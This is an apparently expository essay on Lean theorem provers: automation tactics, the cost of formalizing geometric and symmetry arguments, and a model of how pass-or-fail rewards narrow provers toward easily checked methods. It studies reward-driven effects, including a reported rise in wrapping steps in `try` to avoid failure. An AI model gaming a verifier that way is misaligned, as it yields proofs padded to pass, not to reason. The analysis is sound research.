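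The tactic `omega` handles linear arithmetic over the integers and natural numbers. According to Lean's *Frontend to the omega tactic* page, it gathers the relevant facts from the context and tries to derive a contradiction, solving equations along the way. It splits a fact of the form "P or Q" into cases only if it cannot find a contradiction otherwise. Because it is limited to linear arithmetic, it can't do much with a product of unknowns such as a(a + 1)(a + 2). It works well with `interval_cases`, which removes this problem by replacing a with a number.

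A literal translation of the human proof has to deal with Lean's subtraction on the natural numbers, which stops at zero. Because 3 − 5 is 0, familiar algebra can fail. In *An edge case for (a - b : ℕ) in omega?*, Xu (2025) reports that `omega` could prove 2(2ⁿ − 1) + 1 = 2 × 2ⁿ − 1 only after Xu supplied the fact that 2ⁿ is at least 1. A proof that uses n − 1 must likewise establish that n is at least 1. `linarith` avoids some of the trouble by translating comparisons between natural numbers into comparisons between integers, according to Mathlib's *Linarith preprocessing* page.

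One can also avoid the subtraction by starting from the smallest number. The equation is then a(a + 1)(a + 2) = 24(a + 1), and canceling a + 1 gives a(a + 2) = 24. The user has to find the cancellation lemma, show that a + 1 is not zero, and finish the quadratic. This human argument takes only a few lines, but every step is specific to this problem. The recipe of finding a bound, listing the values and calling `omega` works unchanged on a great many competition problems, and the bound need not be tight. If a ≤ 20 were easier to prove than a ≤ 6, Lean would check twenty cases.

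### Replacing a figure with coordinates

Thales' theorem says that if AB is a diameter of a circle and P is any other point on the circle, the angle at P between PA and PB is a right angle. To prove it with coordinates, put the center at the origin, A at (−r, 0), B at (r, 0) and P at (x, y). Two directions are perpendicular when their dot product is zero, so the goal becomes

(x + r)(x − r) + y² = 0.

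The left side is x² + y² − r², which is zero because P lies on the circle. Once the statement is in this form, a single automation tactic can prove it.

In the classical proof, we draw the line from the center O to P. OA, OP and OB are radii, so triangles OAP and OBP are isosceles and each has equal base angles. If the angle at A is α and the angle at B is β, then OP divides the angle at P into α and β. The angles of triangle ABP add up to 180°, so α + β + (α + β) = 180° and the angle at P is 90°.

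This proof relies on the figure to show that O lies between A and B, and that the line OP therefore splits the angle at P. Ordinary angles add up in this way only if the points are in the right arrangement, and Lean requires a proof that they are. Mathlib reduces this problem by providing angles that include the direction of turning. These always add up, but many equalities between them hold only up to a half turn. Mathlib's *Oriented angles* page explains that such results are written as equalities between twice the angles. A reader who knows the school version of the proof would have to learn this new vocabulary to formalize it.

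The coordinate proof reveals more about why the theorem holds than it may seem to. For a point inside the circle, x² + y² − r² is negative and the angle is obtuse, and for a point outside it is positive and the angle is acute. The calculation therefore passes Steiner's test of varying the object to see how the theorem changes. It also works without coordinates. If A and P are vectors from the center, then B is −A, and (P − A) · (P + A) = |P|² − |A|², which is zero because both lengths are radii. Bogomolny's *Thales' Theorem* includes a picture proof that relies on the same symmetry. It rotates the triangle half a turn around the center, and the triangle and its copy form a rectangle whose diagonals are diameters. Using algebra in geometry is therefore not always brute force. The label fits better when a problem turns into large polynomials whose terms no longer correspond to anything in the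 figure.

In current versions of Lean, neither proof is necessary, because Thales' theorem is a named result in mathlib. The library's version holds for spheres in any dimension. Mathlib's *Angles in circles and sphere* page also includes these results:

- The angle at the center of a circle is twice the angle at the circumference.
- Angles in the same segment are equal, and opposite angles of a four-sided figure inscribed in a circle add up to 180°.
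- The angle at the apex of an isosceles triangle whose apex is the center of a circle is 180° minus twice a base angle.

A later version, Mathlib's *Angles in circles and spheres*, adds the converse of Thales' theorem in the plane, facts about tangent lines, and a law of sines for ordinary angles. A prover that can use these results can write quite traditional geometry. Olympiad problems still involve many facts about which points lie between others or on the same side as others, and each use of a lemma may require some of these facts.

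### Steps that readers fill in for themselves

*Capturing properties of planar diagrams in Lean proof assistant software* (2025) says that simple proofs become long and tedious when they leave gaps for the reader to fill, and that arguments relying on intuition, including many geometric ones, cannot be encoded at all. The second claim is too strong, since someone can usually turn the picture into explicit statements and prove those. But that conversion takes most of the effort, and an argument that was algebraic from the beginning doesn't need it.

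Arguments that rely on a graph take a similar amount of work to write in Lean. Between 0 and 90°, the graph of sin x is an arch above the straight line joining its endpoints, which makes it obvious that sin x ≥ 2x/π, with x in radians. A Lean proof has to show that the sine curve bends downward throughout the interval, usually through its second derivative, and then apply a theorem that such a curve lies above its chords. It also has to evaluate the endpoints and show that x is in the interval. Checking many values of x would not prove the inequality, because the interval contains infinitely many. Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) presents a prover's Lean solutions to all twelve problems of the 2025 Putnam competition. Axiom listed two calculus problems among those that were easy for people but painstaking for the prover.

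Proofs that use a bijection, a one-to-one matching between two collections, also tend to be short on paper and longer in Lean. An example is the forwards-and-backwards proof of the formula for 1 + 2 + … + n, where "backwards" becomes a function that sends k to n + 1 − k. The user has to show that the function stays within the range from 1 to n, that applying it twice returns the original number, and that the subtraction is never cut off at zero. Induction needs none of this. The user checks the formula for n = 0, adds n + 1 to both sides, and leaves the algebra to `ring`. Lange prefers the reversal, but the inductive proof is the natural one to write in Lean unless somebody has already proved a lemma about reversing sums.

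"Without loss of generality" is a phrase that can stand for a great deal of formal work. Harrison, in *Without Loss of Generality*, studies it using HOL Light, another proof assistant, and Schur's inequality, which says that for nonnegative a, b and c and any whole number k ≥ 0,

aᵏ(a − b)(a − c) + bᵏ(b − a)(b − c) + cᵏ(c − a)(c − b) ≥ 0.

The 1964 olympiad inequality is the case k = 1. *OpenAI solves some formal math olympiad problems*, a forum summary of the 2022 announcement, reports that the prover's hints correspond informally to Schur's inequality. A textbook proof assumes that a ≤ b ≤ c, because the expression stays the same however one relabels the three numbers. It then rewrites the left side as

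(c − b)[cᵏ(c − a) − bᵏ(b − a)] + aᵏ(c − a)(b − a).

Since c is at least b and c − a is at least b − a, no part of this is negative. The argument doesn't use the triangle hypothesis, so the 1964 result holds for any nonnegative numbers. The sum of squares found earlier depends on that hypothesis, so it doesn't reveal that the theorem is more general.

One way to formalize "without loss of generality" is to copy the proof six times, once for each order of a, b and c. Harrison calls this clumsy and inefficient and says it doesn't reflect the informal argument. He instead proves a general lemma in a few lines. If a statement P(x, y, z) stays true when one swaps the first two numbers or the last two, and it holds whenever x ≤ y ≤ z, then it holds for all x, y and z. He applies the lemma to Schur's inequality and checks the symmetry automatically.

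Arguments by symmetry are harder to formalize in geometry. A proof can place a point at the origin only if moving the whole figure preserves the angles, lengths and other notions in the theorem, and the proof assistant needs a lemma for each of them. Harrison quotes the mathematician Thomas Hales, who had needed "nearly a hundred lemmas" to justify such arguments in one formalization. Some human formalizers instead repeat the proof for each symmetric case. According to *Formalising Geometric Axioms for Minkowski Spacetime and Without-Loss-of-Generality Theorems* (2022), Scott recommended using a script to do this when formalizing David Hilbert's work on the foundations of geometry.

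Like Scott, other people change their arguments to suit the proof assistant even though no reward trains them to. *The Lebrun--Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026) comes with a partial Lean formalization of about 240,000 lines. Its developers certified the central symmetry result without following every detail of the written proof, partly so that they could choose a path that "lends itself to formalization" with what mathlib provides. Since mathematicians do this when formalizing their own result, a prover rewarded only by Lean probably does too.

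### Cost depends on the library

*Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) reports that algebraic arguments usually grew by a small factor in Lean, whereas spectral arguments (those about eigenvalues) could grow tenfold when they needed new supporting lemmas. One appeal to the Perron–Frobenius theorem, a standard result about eigenvalues, took more than 150 lines. But an algebraic argument could also grow tenfold. A four-line proof of the Skolem–Noether theorem, which is about matrix algebras, took 40 lines of Lean. Missing lemmas seem to explain the large increases better than the area of mathematics does.

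The length of a source text is only weakly related to the work of formalizing it, according to *FormaTheoria* (2026), a project that has written more than 994,000 lines of Lean on finite group theory. *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof* (2026) compares the written and Lean versions of a proof of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, a result about sets of numbers with few distinct sums. The written version has 17 labeled theorems, lemmas and similar statements in about 13,000 words, while the Lean version has at least 910 declarations. Some of the added material is detail that a reader would never want to see, so the ratio is little help in judging whether the argument itself became worse.

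At the other extreme, a formal proof can be shorter than the original, although four times as long is more typical and ten times is not unusual. *A Formalisation of a Special Case of the Union-Closed Conjecture in Isabelle/HOL* (2026) describes a proof that came out slightly shorter in Isabelle, another proof assistant, than on paper, even though about 53 of its 240 lines proved things the original had left out. The formalizers credit good automation and a library that already contained the preliminaries. They also say that formalizing the argument improved their understanding of it.

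A good lemma therefore takes little text to use in Lean once somebody has proved it. Citing Thales' theorem is shorter than setting up coordinates, and a lemma about reversing sums makes the forwards-and-backwards proof short again. Harrison did the same for geometry with a tactic that moves a chosen point to the origin. The tactic uses a list of facts about which notions the move preserves, so each new notion needs one lemma, and every later proof can then use the symmetry in a single command. The initial work is considerable, but afterwards an explanatory style of argument takes less work than repetition.

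Better automation can favor either brute-force or conceptual arguments. The Lean Language Reference's *Linear Arithmetic Solver* page describes `grind`, a tactic that combines solvers for algebra, integer arithmetic and linear inequalities. Such a tactic makes calculation easier, but it can also prove the side conditions that make a conceptual proof tedious, such as that a number is not zero or that an index is in range.

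Brute force also takes more computation as the numbers grow. In the AMC problem, suppose the product of the three consecutive integers were 333,333 times their sum instead of 8 times. The human proof would barely change, since n² − 1 = 999,999 gives n = 1,000. Kimina-Prover's method would have to create at least 999 cases and run `omega` on each one, and it might not finish within the time limit. Facts of the form a ≠ b cause a similar problem, because each means that a is either smaller or larger than b. With k of them, `linarith` would have to check 2ᵏ combinations, so by default it does not split them. These tactics need the least computation when the numbers are small and the variables are few, as they usually are in competition problems.

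## How a pass-or-fail reward can favor the cheaper argument

Some arguments take far less work than others to write in Lean. Four premises lead from that fact to the worry that training on Lean's verdicts makes provers less insightful:

1. The reward ignores the method, so any proof that Lean accepts earns the same.
2. Methods differ in how often they pass.
3. Training makes the methods that pass more often more common.
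4. Those methods are less insightful than the ones they replace.

Liang and colleagues argue that a binary reward trains provers to suppress their reasoning abilities and break goals into trivial pieces that tactics such as `ring` and `omega` can solve. They support this claim mainly with example proofs.

The premise that the reward ignores the method is true of most provers almost by definition. The exceptions are AlphaProof's reward of −1 per tactic and rewards that developers design for style. The other premises are empirical claims.

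### A model of selection

Suppose a prover has two ways to attack a family of theorems, an insightful method A and a brute-force method B. A method's pass rate q is the product of two probabilities:

q = s × f.

The factor s is the chance that the argument is sound. The factor f is the chance that the model successfully formalizes a sound argument, which means writing it in Lean with the available library and within the limits on length and checking time. For example, the 15-second limit in Kim and Yun's experiments affects f.

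Suppose expert iteration trains the model to use each method as often as that method appears among the accepted proofs. Then each round multiplies the odds that the model uses B rather than A by q_B/q_A.

Suppose, for illustration, that both methods are sound half the time, with f = 0.1 for A and f = 0.4 for B. The pass rates are then 5% and 20%, so the odds of the model using B quadruple each round. If the model starts by using A in 800 of 1,000 attempts and B in the other 200, 40 attempts with each method pass. The model therefore trains on an even mixture.

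| Rounds of training | Share of attempts using A | Overall pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 8% |
| 1 | 50% | 12.5% |
| 2 | 20% | 17% |
| 3 | 6% | 19% |

Nothing in this process penalizes a correct proof by method A. Someone watching only the pass rate would see steady improvement.

Policy-gradient methods push in the same direction. In the simplest version, the model has one adjustable score per method and converts the scores into probabilities p_A and p_B. The odds then change at the rate

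d/dt log(p_B/p_A) = 2 p_A p_B (q_B − q_A),

where t is training time. The speed depends on the difference between the pass rates, whereas in expert iteration it depends on their ratio. It is also slow while either method is rare. In a large GRPO group at the start of the example, a correct proof gets an adjusted score of about +3.4 and a failure about −0.3. Because A fails more often, its attempts average −0.11 and B's average +0.44.

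The rising pass rate can hide a loss. Take a hard problem that only A can solve, again with a 5% pass rate. The chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.05 p_A)ᴺ.

With 64 attempts, this is about 93% when A's share is 80%, but about 17% when A's share is 6%. Getting back to 93% would take nearly 900 attempts. These figures are also illustrative, but the risk is general. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that if some limited number of correct outputs might stop working, a model does best in the worst case when it spreads its probability evenly over all correct outputs.

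### Evidence that training amplifies what passes

Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, tested amplification under unusually controlled conditions. They trained small models from scratch on mathematical text that included worked solutions in three recognizable formats, two in code and one in ordinary prose, then rewarded them for correct answers to grade-school word problems. Models with 150 million parameters typically converged on one code format during their first pass through the problems. This was usually the format that was most accurate at the start, as the selection model predicts, but not always the most common. In one run, it began with 28% of the solutions and soon took over.

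There were exceptions. When the original text contained twice as many examples of the other code format, the model converged on that less accurate format instead, and overall accuracy fell. A model with a billion parameters converged on prose, which had been its rarest format and not its most accurate. Fixed pass rates can't explain that result, so the larger model presumably became better at prose solutions as it trained.

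In *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Li and Zou (2025) studied models trained on arithmetic puzzles and harder mathematics problems, also with rewards for correct answers. Training moved the models toward approaches with higher success rates, but often left each approach's success rate about the same.

That stability determines whether the shift compounds. In the example, B keeps gaining because A keeps failing more often. Suppose instead that the model learns to avoid the failures of both methods. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, shows that a pass-or-fail reward with a very small penalty for drifting from the starting model ideally produces the starting model with its invalid outputs removed and the relative odds of its valid outputs unchanged. A's share would then fall from 80% to 50%, since the two methods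 produced equally many valid proofs at the start. It would stay there because every attempt would pass, leaving B with no advantage.

Real models cannot represent this ideal exactly, and Dymetman argues that they tend to collapse further. In a toy case with five possible outputs, three of them valid, one candidate model closely resembles the ideal and gives a valid output 93% of the time. Another does so 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single output. When the drift penalty is small enough, training selects the second model because its outputs are valid more often. A real prover probably falls somewhere between a single shift and an endless one, because it learns to avoid some failures but still encounters new theorems on which its methods fail at different rates.

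### Losing methods that pass equally often

In the selection model, two methods with equal pass rates keep their shares forever. Actual training seems less stable. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) built tasks with several solutions, such as coloring a graph, and used a program to check each answer and identify which solution it was. After they trained a three-billion-parameter model with pass-or-fail rewards, two correct answers to the same task differed less often in 14 of 15 comparisons. The model solved 73 of 128 Python problems in more than one way before training, and as few as 22 afterwards.

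Their explanation is a feedback loop in which a solution that happens to be slightly more common turns up in more samples, receives more reinforcement and becomes more common still. Theorists disagree about how widely the loop applies. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) derives it for STaR, a relative of expert iteration, but finds that GRPO roughly preserves the proportions among correct solutions, apart from random drift. Huang, Xu and Li are more pessimistic in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026). They group solutions by whether reinforcing one also makes another more likely, and these groups roughly match the methods a person would recognize. They prove that, under certain conditions on the learning rate and solution length, GRPO and two similar algorithms concentrate on one group with high probability.

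Lean provers also lose variety. In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) trained DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, an openly available prover, with GRPO. The trained model did better than the original with up to 16 attempts per theorem, but worse with hundreds. Training almost never raised the probability of the least likely correct proofs, and the number of distinct proofs declined. Distinct proofs may use the same method and differ only in details, so this is better evidence that the proofs' text became less varied than that their ideas did.

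Prompting may recover some of the proofs that become rare. In *Inference-Time Diversity in RL-Trained Lean Theorem Provers* (2026), a later DeepSeek prover was given outlines of tactics to follow. This raised the number of miniF2F problems it solved only from 126 to 127 out of 244, but the 127 included three that none of the comparison runs had solved.

This kind of feedback loop can preserve whichever method the starting model used most often. If the prover was first trained to imitate mathlib's human-written proofs, that method might be an insightful one. These results support the claim that training narrows the range of methods a prover uses, but they don't establish that the remaining methods are brute force.

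### Whether the cheaper method is the less insightful one

Methods almost certainly differ in their pass rates, given how differently they fare in Lean. But the fourfold gap in the example is a guess, because there seem to be no published values of f for different kinds of argument about the same theorems.

Differences in soundness could also cancel this effect. If a model's long calculations were sound 20% of the time and its short conceptual arguments 80% of the time, both methods in the example would pass 8% of the time, and the reward would favor neither. Such a difference is more likely in prose than in Lean, where automation tactics do much of the calculating and make few mistakes that matter.

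The premise that easier methods are less insightful is the weakest of the four, because it holds for some theorems, such as the AMC problem about three consecutive integers, but fails for others, such as Thales' theorem. When the library already contains the right idea, selection favors that idea for the same reason it favors `omega` elsewhere. The diversity experiments can't show how often each case occurs, because they didn't measure how insightful the solutions were. D'Aliberti and colleagues acknowledge that counting solutions doesn't measure the value of each one.

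### What can stop or slow the shift

Training on problems that brute force can't solve favors insight, because every accepted proof of them uses A. In the example, though, if developers pool all the accepted proofs, A gains ground overall only when B fails on more than three-quarters of the training problems. GRPO gives hard problems more weight than pooling does, because it scores a success higher when fewer attempts in its group succeed. A success scores +4.9 on a problem with a 4% pass rate but only +1 on one with a 50% pass rate.

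The model still has to find a proof by method A before it can learn from one. When A's share is down to 6%, a batch of 64 attempts at the hard problem contains no successful proof about 83% of the time. So it matters whether hard problems appear early in training or only after the model has nearly stopped using the method they need. Chen, Li and Zou prove a related result for models with several methods. If the best method is rare and the second-best is already above average, training can take an extremely long time to switch to the best one.

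A prover could also learn to use B on ordinary theorems and A on hard ones, which would avoid the drop from 93% to 17%. The reward allows this because the prover reads the theorem before choosing a method. But *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) reports that models tend to apply strategies from problems they solve easily to other problems. Hard problems can also look like easy ones, as the AMC problem does when 333,333 replaces 8.

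Developers can limit how many proofs they keep per problem. Suppose the model uses A and B equally often and makes 64 attempts at each of two problems, one ordinary and one that only A can solve. On average, the ordinary problem yields 1.6 proofs by A and 6.4 by B, while the hard one yields 1.6 by A. Training on all of them lowers A's share from 50% to 33%. If the developers instead keep one randomly chosen proof per problem, A's share rises to about 56%, because the ordinary problem now contributes one proof instead of about eight. The cap would not help if every problem were ordinary, since a random accepted proof would still use B four times out of five.

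A cap on each method would help even there. d'Aliberti and colleagues store one example of every solution the model finds and rehearse them all equally, which improved both accuracy and diversity on their tasks. But their checker can distinguish between solutions, while Lean's verdict doesn't identify a proof's method.

Another brake is a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The usual penalty multiplies a measure of the difference between the two models, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, by a coefficient β. If each method's pass rate stays fixed, Chen, Li and Zou show that the optimal model multiplies the starting odds of B over A by

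exp((q_B − q_A)/β),

however long training continues. With the illustrative pass rates and β = 0.1, this factor is about 4.5 and A settles at 47%. With β = 0.02, A falls to about 0.2%. Typical coefficients are small, around 0.001, so the penalty would hardly protect A at all. Huang and colleagues prove more generally that a fixed penalty cannot prevent concentration on one strategy when the gap in reward is large enough relative to β.

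Experiments with stronger penalties gave mixed results:

- Zhao and colleagues raised the coefficient tenfold and preserved some prose solutions with similar accuracy.
- He and colleagues raised theirs fivefold. This stopped their prover from falling behind its starting model at large numbers of attempts, but it brought little improvement over that model.
- d'Aliberti and colleagues found that matching the diversity of their stored-example method with a KL penalty cost accuracy on average.

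The form of the penalty also matters. In *The Choice of Divergence* (2025), the usual KL penalty led to a single style of solution, while reversing the direction of the comparison preserved several. After training, developers can also average a model's weights with those of its starting model. In *Goedel-Prover-V2* (2025), the right mixture solved more problems when the Lean prover had many attempts. Restarting from the original model in each round of expert iteration may have a similar effect. Zhao and colleagues did this and saw only a mild shift toward one format.

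### When Lean checks a translation

In a pipeline that translates prose into Lean, let s be the chance that the prose argument is sound, and f the chance that the translator turns a sound argument into Lean code that passes. Liang and colleagues call automatic translation "fragile and error-prone", which suggests that f was well below 1 for 2025 systems.

A better translator weakens the selection against A. If it raised f from 0.1 to 0.3 for A and left it at 0.4 for B, three rounds of expert iteration would reduce A's share from 80% to 63%, compared with 6% in the original example. Repeated attempts also help. With eight independent translations of each proof, f rises from 0.1 to 0.57 for A and from 0.4 to 0.98 for B, so the ratio of the pass rates falls from 4 to 1.7. Extra attempts help much less if the translator fails for the same reason every time.

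A translator can also repair a faulty argument, as the chatbot did when it replaced a wrong factorization with the right one. The pass rate then needs another term:

q = s × f + (1 − s) × g,

where g is the chance that an unsound argument comes back as valid Lean. When a prover writes its own Lean, g is zero, because Lean checks the argument itself. If a translator repairs unsound arguments as reliably as it translates sound ones, g equals f and the formula reduces to q = f. The reward then favors prose that leads the translator to a proof, whether or not the prose is correct.

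## What changed in provers trained on checked proofs

The selection model predicts that training a prover on whether Lean accepts its proofs makes easily formalized methods more common. A direct test would give the same theorems to a prover before and after this training and have mathematicians compare the arguments. No published study seems to do all of this, but several do part of it.

### The case that training suppresses insight

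The strongest claim comes from Liang and colleagues, who blame the pass-or-fail reward for provers' failures on olympiad problems. Their main example is Problem 1 of the 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad, which asks for all functions f from the integers to the integers such that, for all a and b,

f(2a) + 2f(b) = f(f(a + b)).

They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model from Google, to break the problem into lemmas stated in Lean, without proving them. Its plan amounts to this:

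1. Set a = 0 to get f(f(b)) = 2f(b) + f(0).
2. Set b = 0 and compare with step 1 to get f(2a) = 2f(a) − f(0).
3. Put both results into the original equation to get f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b) − f(0).
4. Conclude that f(x) = cx + f(0) for some integer c.
5. Put this formula into step 1, which leaves only c = 0 and c = 2.

The solutions are f(x) = 0 and f(x) = 2x + d for any integer d. Most of the insight is in step 3, which shows that f preserves addition apart from the constant f(0).

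DeepSeek-Prover-V2, then the strongest publicly available prover, worked very differently in the three attempts that Liang and colleagues sampled. One attempt substituted about 25 pairs of values into the equation and ran general algebra tactics on all the results at once. Another asserted that f(x) = 2x + f(0) before showing that f is linear. The third made a similar assertion and passed many substitutions to `omega`. The first attempt's substitutions included those from steps 1 and 2, but the prover never separated the useful equations from the rest, which is what Lange means when he says that brute force isn't selective.

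Kim and Yun saw similar behavior on this problem from a smaller prover they had trained. It substituted all nine pairs of the numbers 0, 1 and 2 and then called `omega`. That can't work, because the nine equations describe f at only a few integers and the theorem is about all integers. Their training method scores individual tactics, but it would penalize only the failed `omega` call, since every substitution was valid.

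Provers do behave this way, but neither example shows that the reward caused this. Gemini is not an earlier version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2, and the two models had different tasks. Gemini only had to write a plan and was prompted to avoid trivial splits such as case analysis, while the prover had to write a complete proof that Lean would accept. Three attempts at one problem are also a very small sample.

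Liang and colleagues include one before-and-after comparison, though it doesn't involve proofs. They gave ordinary mathematics problems to a seven-billion-parameter version of Kimina-Prover and to the general mathematics model from which its developers built it. On MATH, a standard collection of problems, accuracy fell from 83.6% to 78.7%. On the 2024 AIME, an American competition, it fell from 16.7% to 11.0%, a difference of less than two problems out of 30.

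Yu, Peng and colleagues (2025) point out in *FormalMATH* that this version of Kimina-Prover learned by imitating a larger model's proofs. The larger model had learned from Lean's proof checks, so the reward may have affected the smaller one indirectly. But specializing a small model in almost anything can make it lose some general ability, and the accuracy of its final answers is weak evidence of how insightful its proofs are.

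Liang and colleagues propose to remedy this by dividing the work between models. Gemini suggests lemmas, and a small version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 makes up to 128 attempts to prove each one. The system discards the unproved lemmas and uses the rest to prove the theorem. The same prover initially handled this last stage, but it tended to start from scratch without using the lemmas, so the researchers used Gemini and OpenAI's o3 for that stage instead. The system solved five non-geometry olympiad problems from 2000 to 2024 that reportedly no open prover had solved: 2000 Problem 2, 2005 Problem 3, 2011 Problem 3, 2019 Problem 1 and 2020 Problem 2.

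Good lemmas evidently help, but the new design also brought in two much stronger models, so its success can't be credited to escaping the reward. When the system failed, Gemini's plan was usually plausible but the prover couldn't prove one of the lemmas. When Liang and colleagues proved those lemmas by hand or assumed them, the system solved many more problems. They also noticed that Gemini was good at breaking problems into orderly steps but rarely found the single clever idea that many official solutions depend on. Gemini wasn't specialized in Lean, so a model can evidently lack that kind of ingenuity for other reasons.

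The gap that motivated their work has since closed. In mid-2025 they could cite a success rate above 80% for prose solutions to PutnamBench problems and below 8% for the best Lean prover, but systems that write Lean have now solved the entire benchmark. Low solve rates therefore no longer support the claim that the reward severely limits provers. The new systems' success doesn't prove that the reward is harmless, though, because they combine models with search and other tools.

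### Automation, clutter and hedging

Yu and colleagues sampled 100 failed proofs from each of five provers, had a language model label the errors by type, and asked human experts to correct the labels. Misuse of automation tactics appeared in 43% to 78% of the failures, depending on the prover.

One of the failed proofs concerns an inequality for positive numbers a, b and c:

1/(a³ + b³ + abc) + 1/(b³ + c³ + abc) + 1/(c³ + a³ + abc) ≤ 1/(abc).

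The prover tried to clear the fractions and call `nlinarith`, with the squares of a − b, b − c and c − a as hints. Clearing all the denominators produces polynomials of degree 9 with up to 55 terms, far too many for the tactic. A person can use the same squares on one fraction at a time. Since

a³ + b³ − ab(a + b) = (a + b)(a − b)² ≥ 0,

the first denominator is at least ab(a + b + c). The first fraction is therefore at most c/(abc(a + b + c)). The other two have the same bound with a or b on top, and the three bounds add up to 1/(abc). (The alternative that Yu and colleagues sketch is too weak. It bounds each fraction by 1/(abc), so the sum could be three times too large.) The prover picked the right hints but used them at the wrong point in the argument.

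Error rates among failed proofs don't measure how often successful proofs rely on automation, or whether training increased that reliance. Two of the five provers allow a rough comparison because they are the same model, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, before and after reinforcement learning. Among their failed proofs, misuse of automation rose from 62% to 65%, a difference well within chance for samples of this size. Redundant hypotheses rose from 18% to 34%, while incomplete proofs fell from 77% to 62%. On this evidence, reinforcement learning made the failed proofs more cluttered, but the model already depended on automation before that training.

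Yu and colleagues ran a second experiment to test whether a human solution would help. They ran both versions of the model on 425 problems, with up to 3,200 attempts at each. The model either wrote only Lean, reasoned in prose as it went, or reasoned in prose with a human-written solution in the prompt.

| | Lean only | Own reasoning | Human solution supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 50.6% | 49.2% |
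| After reinforcement learning | 49.8% | 51.7% | 51.2% |

Supplying a human solution worked better than using no prose but slightly worse than letting the model reason for itself. The last two columns differ by about six problems before reinforcement learning and two after it. Yu and colleagues suggest that human solutions leave out details that Lean's tactics need.

The paper's own example has a different explanation. The problem is to show that x³ + y⁴ = 7 has no integer solutions. The supplied proof claims that x³ + y⁴ can never leave the same remainder as 7 after division by 7. But 7 leaves remainder 0, and so does x³ + y⁴ when x and y are both multiples of 7, so there is no contradiction and Lean was right to reject the proof. Without the supplied solution, the model used remainders after division by 13. Cubes leave 0, 1, 5, 8 or 12, fourth powers leave 0, 1, 3 or 9, and no pair adds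 up to 7 or 20. Most of the Lean proof is case-checking, but choosing 13 was a good idea. Cubes and fourth powers each have few possible remainders after division by 13 because 12, one less than 13, is a multiple of both 3 and 4.

*Goedel-Prover* (2025) reports cleaner before-and-after numbers for a prover that had already gone through several rounds of expert iteration. The prover was then trained further in two ways, with GRPO and with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of outputs to favor the better one in each pair.

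| Further training | Solved in 32 attempts | Solved in 3,200 attempts | Average proof length (start = 100) | Uses of `try` per proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 62.7% | 100 | 1.50 |
| GRPO | 60.5% | 63.1% | 119 | 5.16 |
| DPO | 60.3% | 64.6% | 163 | 10.89 |
| DPO with a length penalty | 59.8% | 63.1% | 103 | 1.11 |

The command `try` runs a tactic and carries on even if the tactic fails. Wrapping an uncertain step in `try` therefore removes one way for the proof to fail. The reward doesn't penalize this, so training makes it more common. This is good evidence that pass-or-fail training can change how proofs are written in ways that have no mathematical value. It isn't evidence of brute force, though, because a proof can contain a good idea and still be full of `try`. A length penalty eliminated this use of `try` and kept most of the gain at 32 attempts.

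The mix of training problems also matters. *Goedel-Prover* compared results on miniF2F with results on ProofNet, a set of undergraduate theorems that rely more on definitions and concepts. Across training rounds and settings, models that did better on one tended to do worse on the other. Adding mathlib's human-written proofs to one round raised the ProofNet score from 13.3% to 15.6% and lowered the miniF2F score from 56.6% to 54.1%. A prover trained mostly on competition problems may therefore get worse at conceptual mathematics even if the reward itself is neutral.

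*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) found a small change in how proofs are structured where Goedel-Prover-V2 splits a goal into exactly two parts. The second part was heavier in 35% of these splits in the imitation-training data, and in 29% in the final model's proofs of the same theorems. Evenly balanced splits rose from 51% to 56%. This fits the selection model if lopsided splits are harder to finish, but a balanced split is no less insightful than a lopsided one.

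*Inference-Time Diversity in RL-Trained Lean Theorem Provers* concludes that reinforcement learning gave the older DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 both its ability to prove theorems and its narrowness. The base model solved none of miniF2F's 244 problems. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 42 in 32 attempts and no more in 64, but it solved 60 when the prompts included a variety of opening tactics and hints. However, the reinforcement-trained model had also been through imitation training, which the base model had not. *Goedel-Prover* reports that the model solves 48.2% of miniF2F after imitation training and 50.0% after reinforcement learning, so most of the ability came from imitation. Both rates are almost three times the 17% (42 of 244) in the first paper, which suggests that something about that experiment's setup held the model back.

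### One model at three stages

Comparisons of proof length can mislead when the problems change. *BFS-Prover* (2025) reports that a prover's average proof grew longer over successive rounds of expert iteration, and takes this as a sign that the model was proving deeper theorems. In *REAP*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) kept the problems fixed by comparing only proofs of the 151 miniF2F problems that Reaper-1, a prover with 1.7 billion parameters, could solve at all three stages they examined.

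Reaper-1 first learned to imitate tactics, mainly from existing Lean proofs and mathlib. It then went through five stages of reinforcement learning on a pool of about 25,000 problems, searching for proofs and training on the ones it found. With 32 attempts per problem, it solved 62.3% of miniF2F after imitation training, 78.3% after stage 4 and 79.9% after stage 5. Its proofs changed much more between the last two stages than its solve rate did:

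| | After imitation | After stage 4 | After stage 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean steps per proof | 21.7 | 11.2 | 5.2 |
| Median steps per proof | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| Tactics per step | 1.38 | 1.38 | 2.80 |
| Tactics per proof (steps × tactics per step) | about 30 | about 15 | about 15 |
| Steps that chain tactics with `<;>` | 2.9% | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Median checking time per step | 12.0 ms | 15.2 ms | 43.2 ms |

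A step is one command that the search sends to Lean, and it can contain several tactics. The checking times cover every command tried in the searches, including commands for problems outside the 151.

Up to stage 4, the proofs really did get shorter, with the number of tactics falling by about half. After that, the number of tactics hardly changed, but the model put them into half as many steps.

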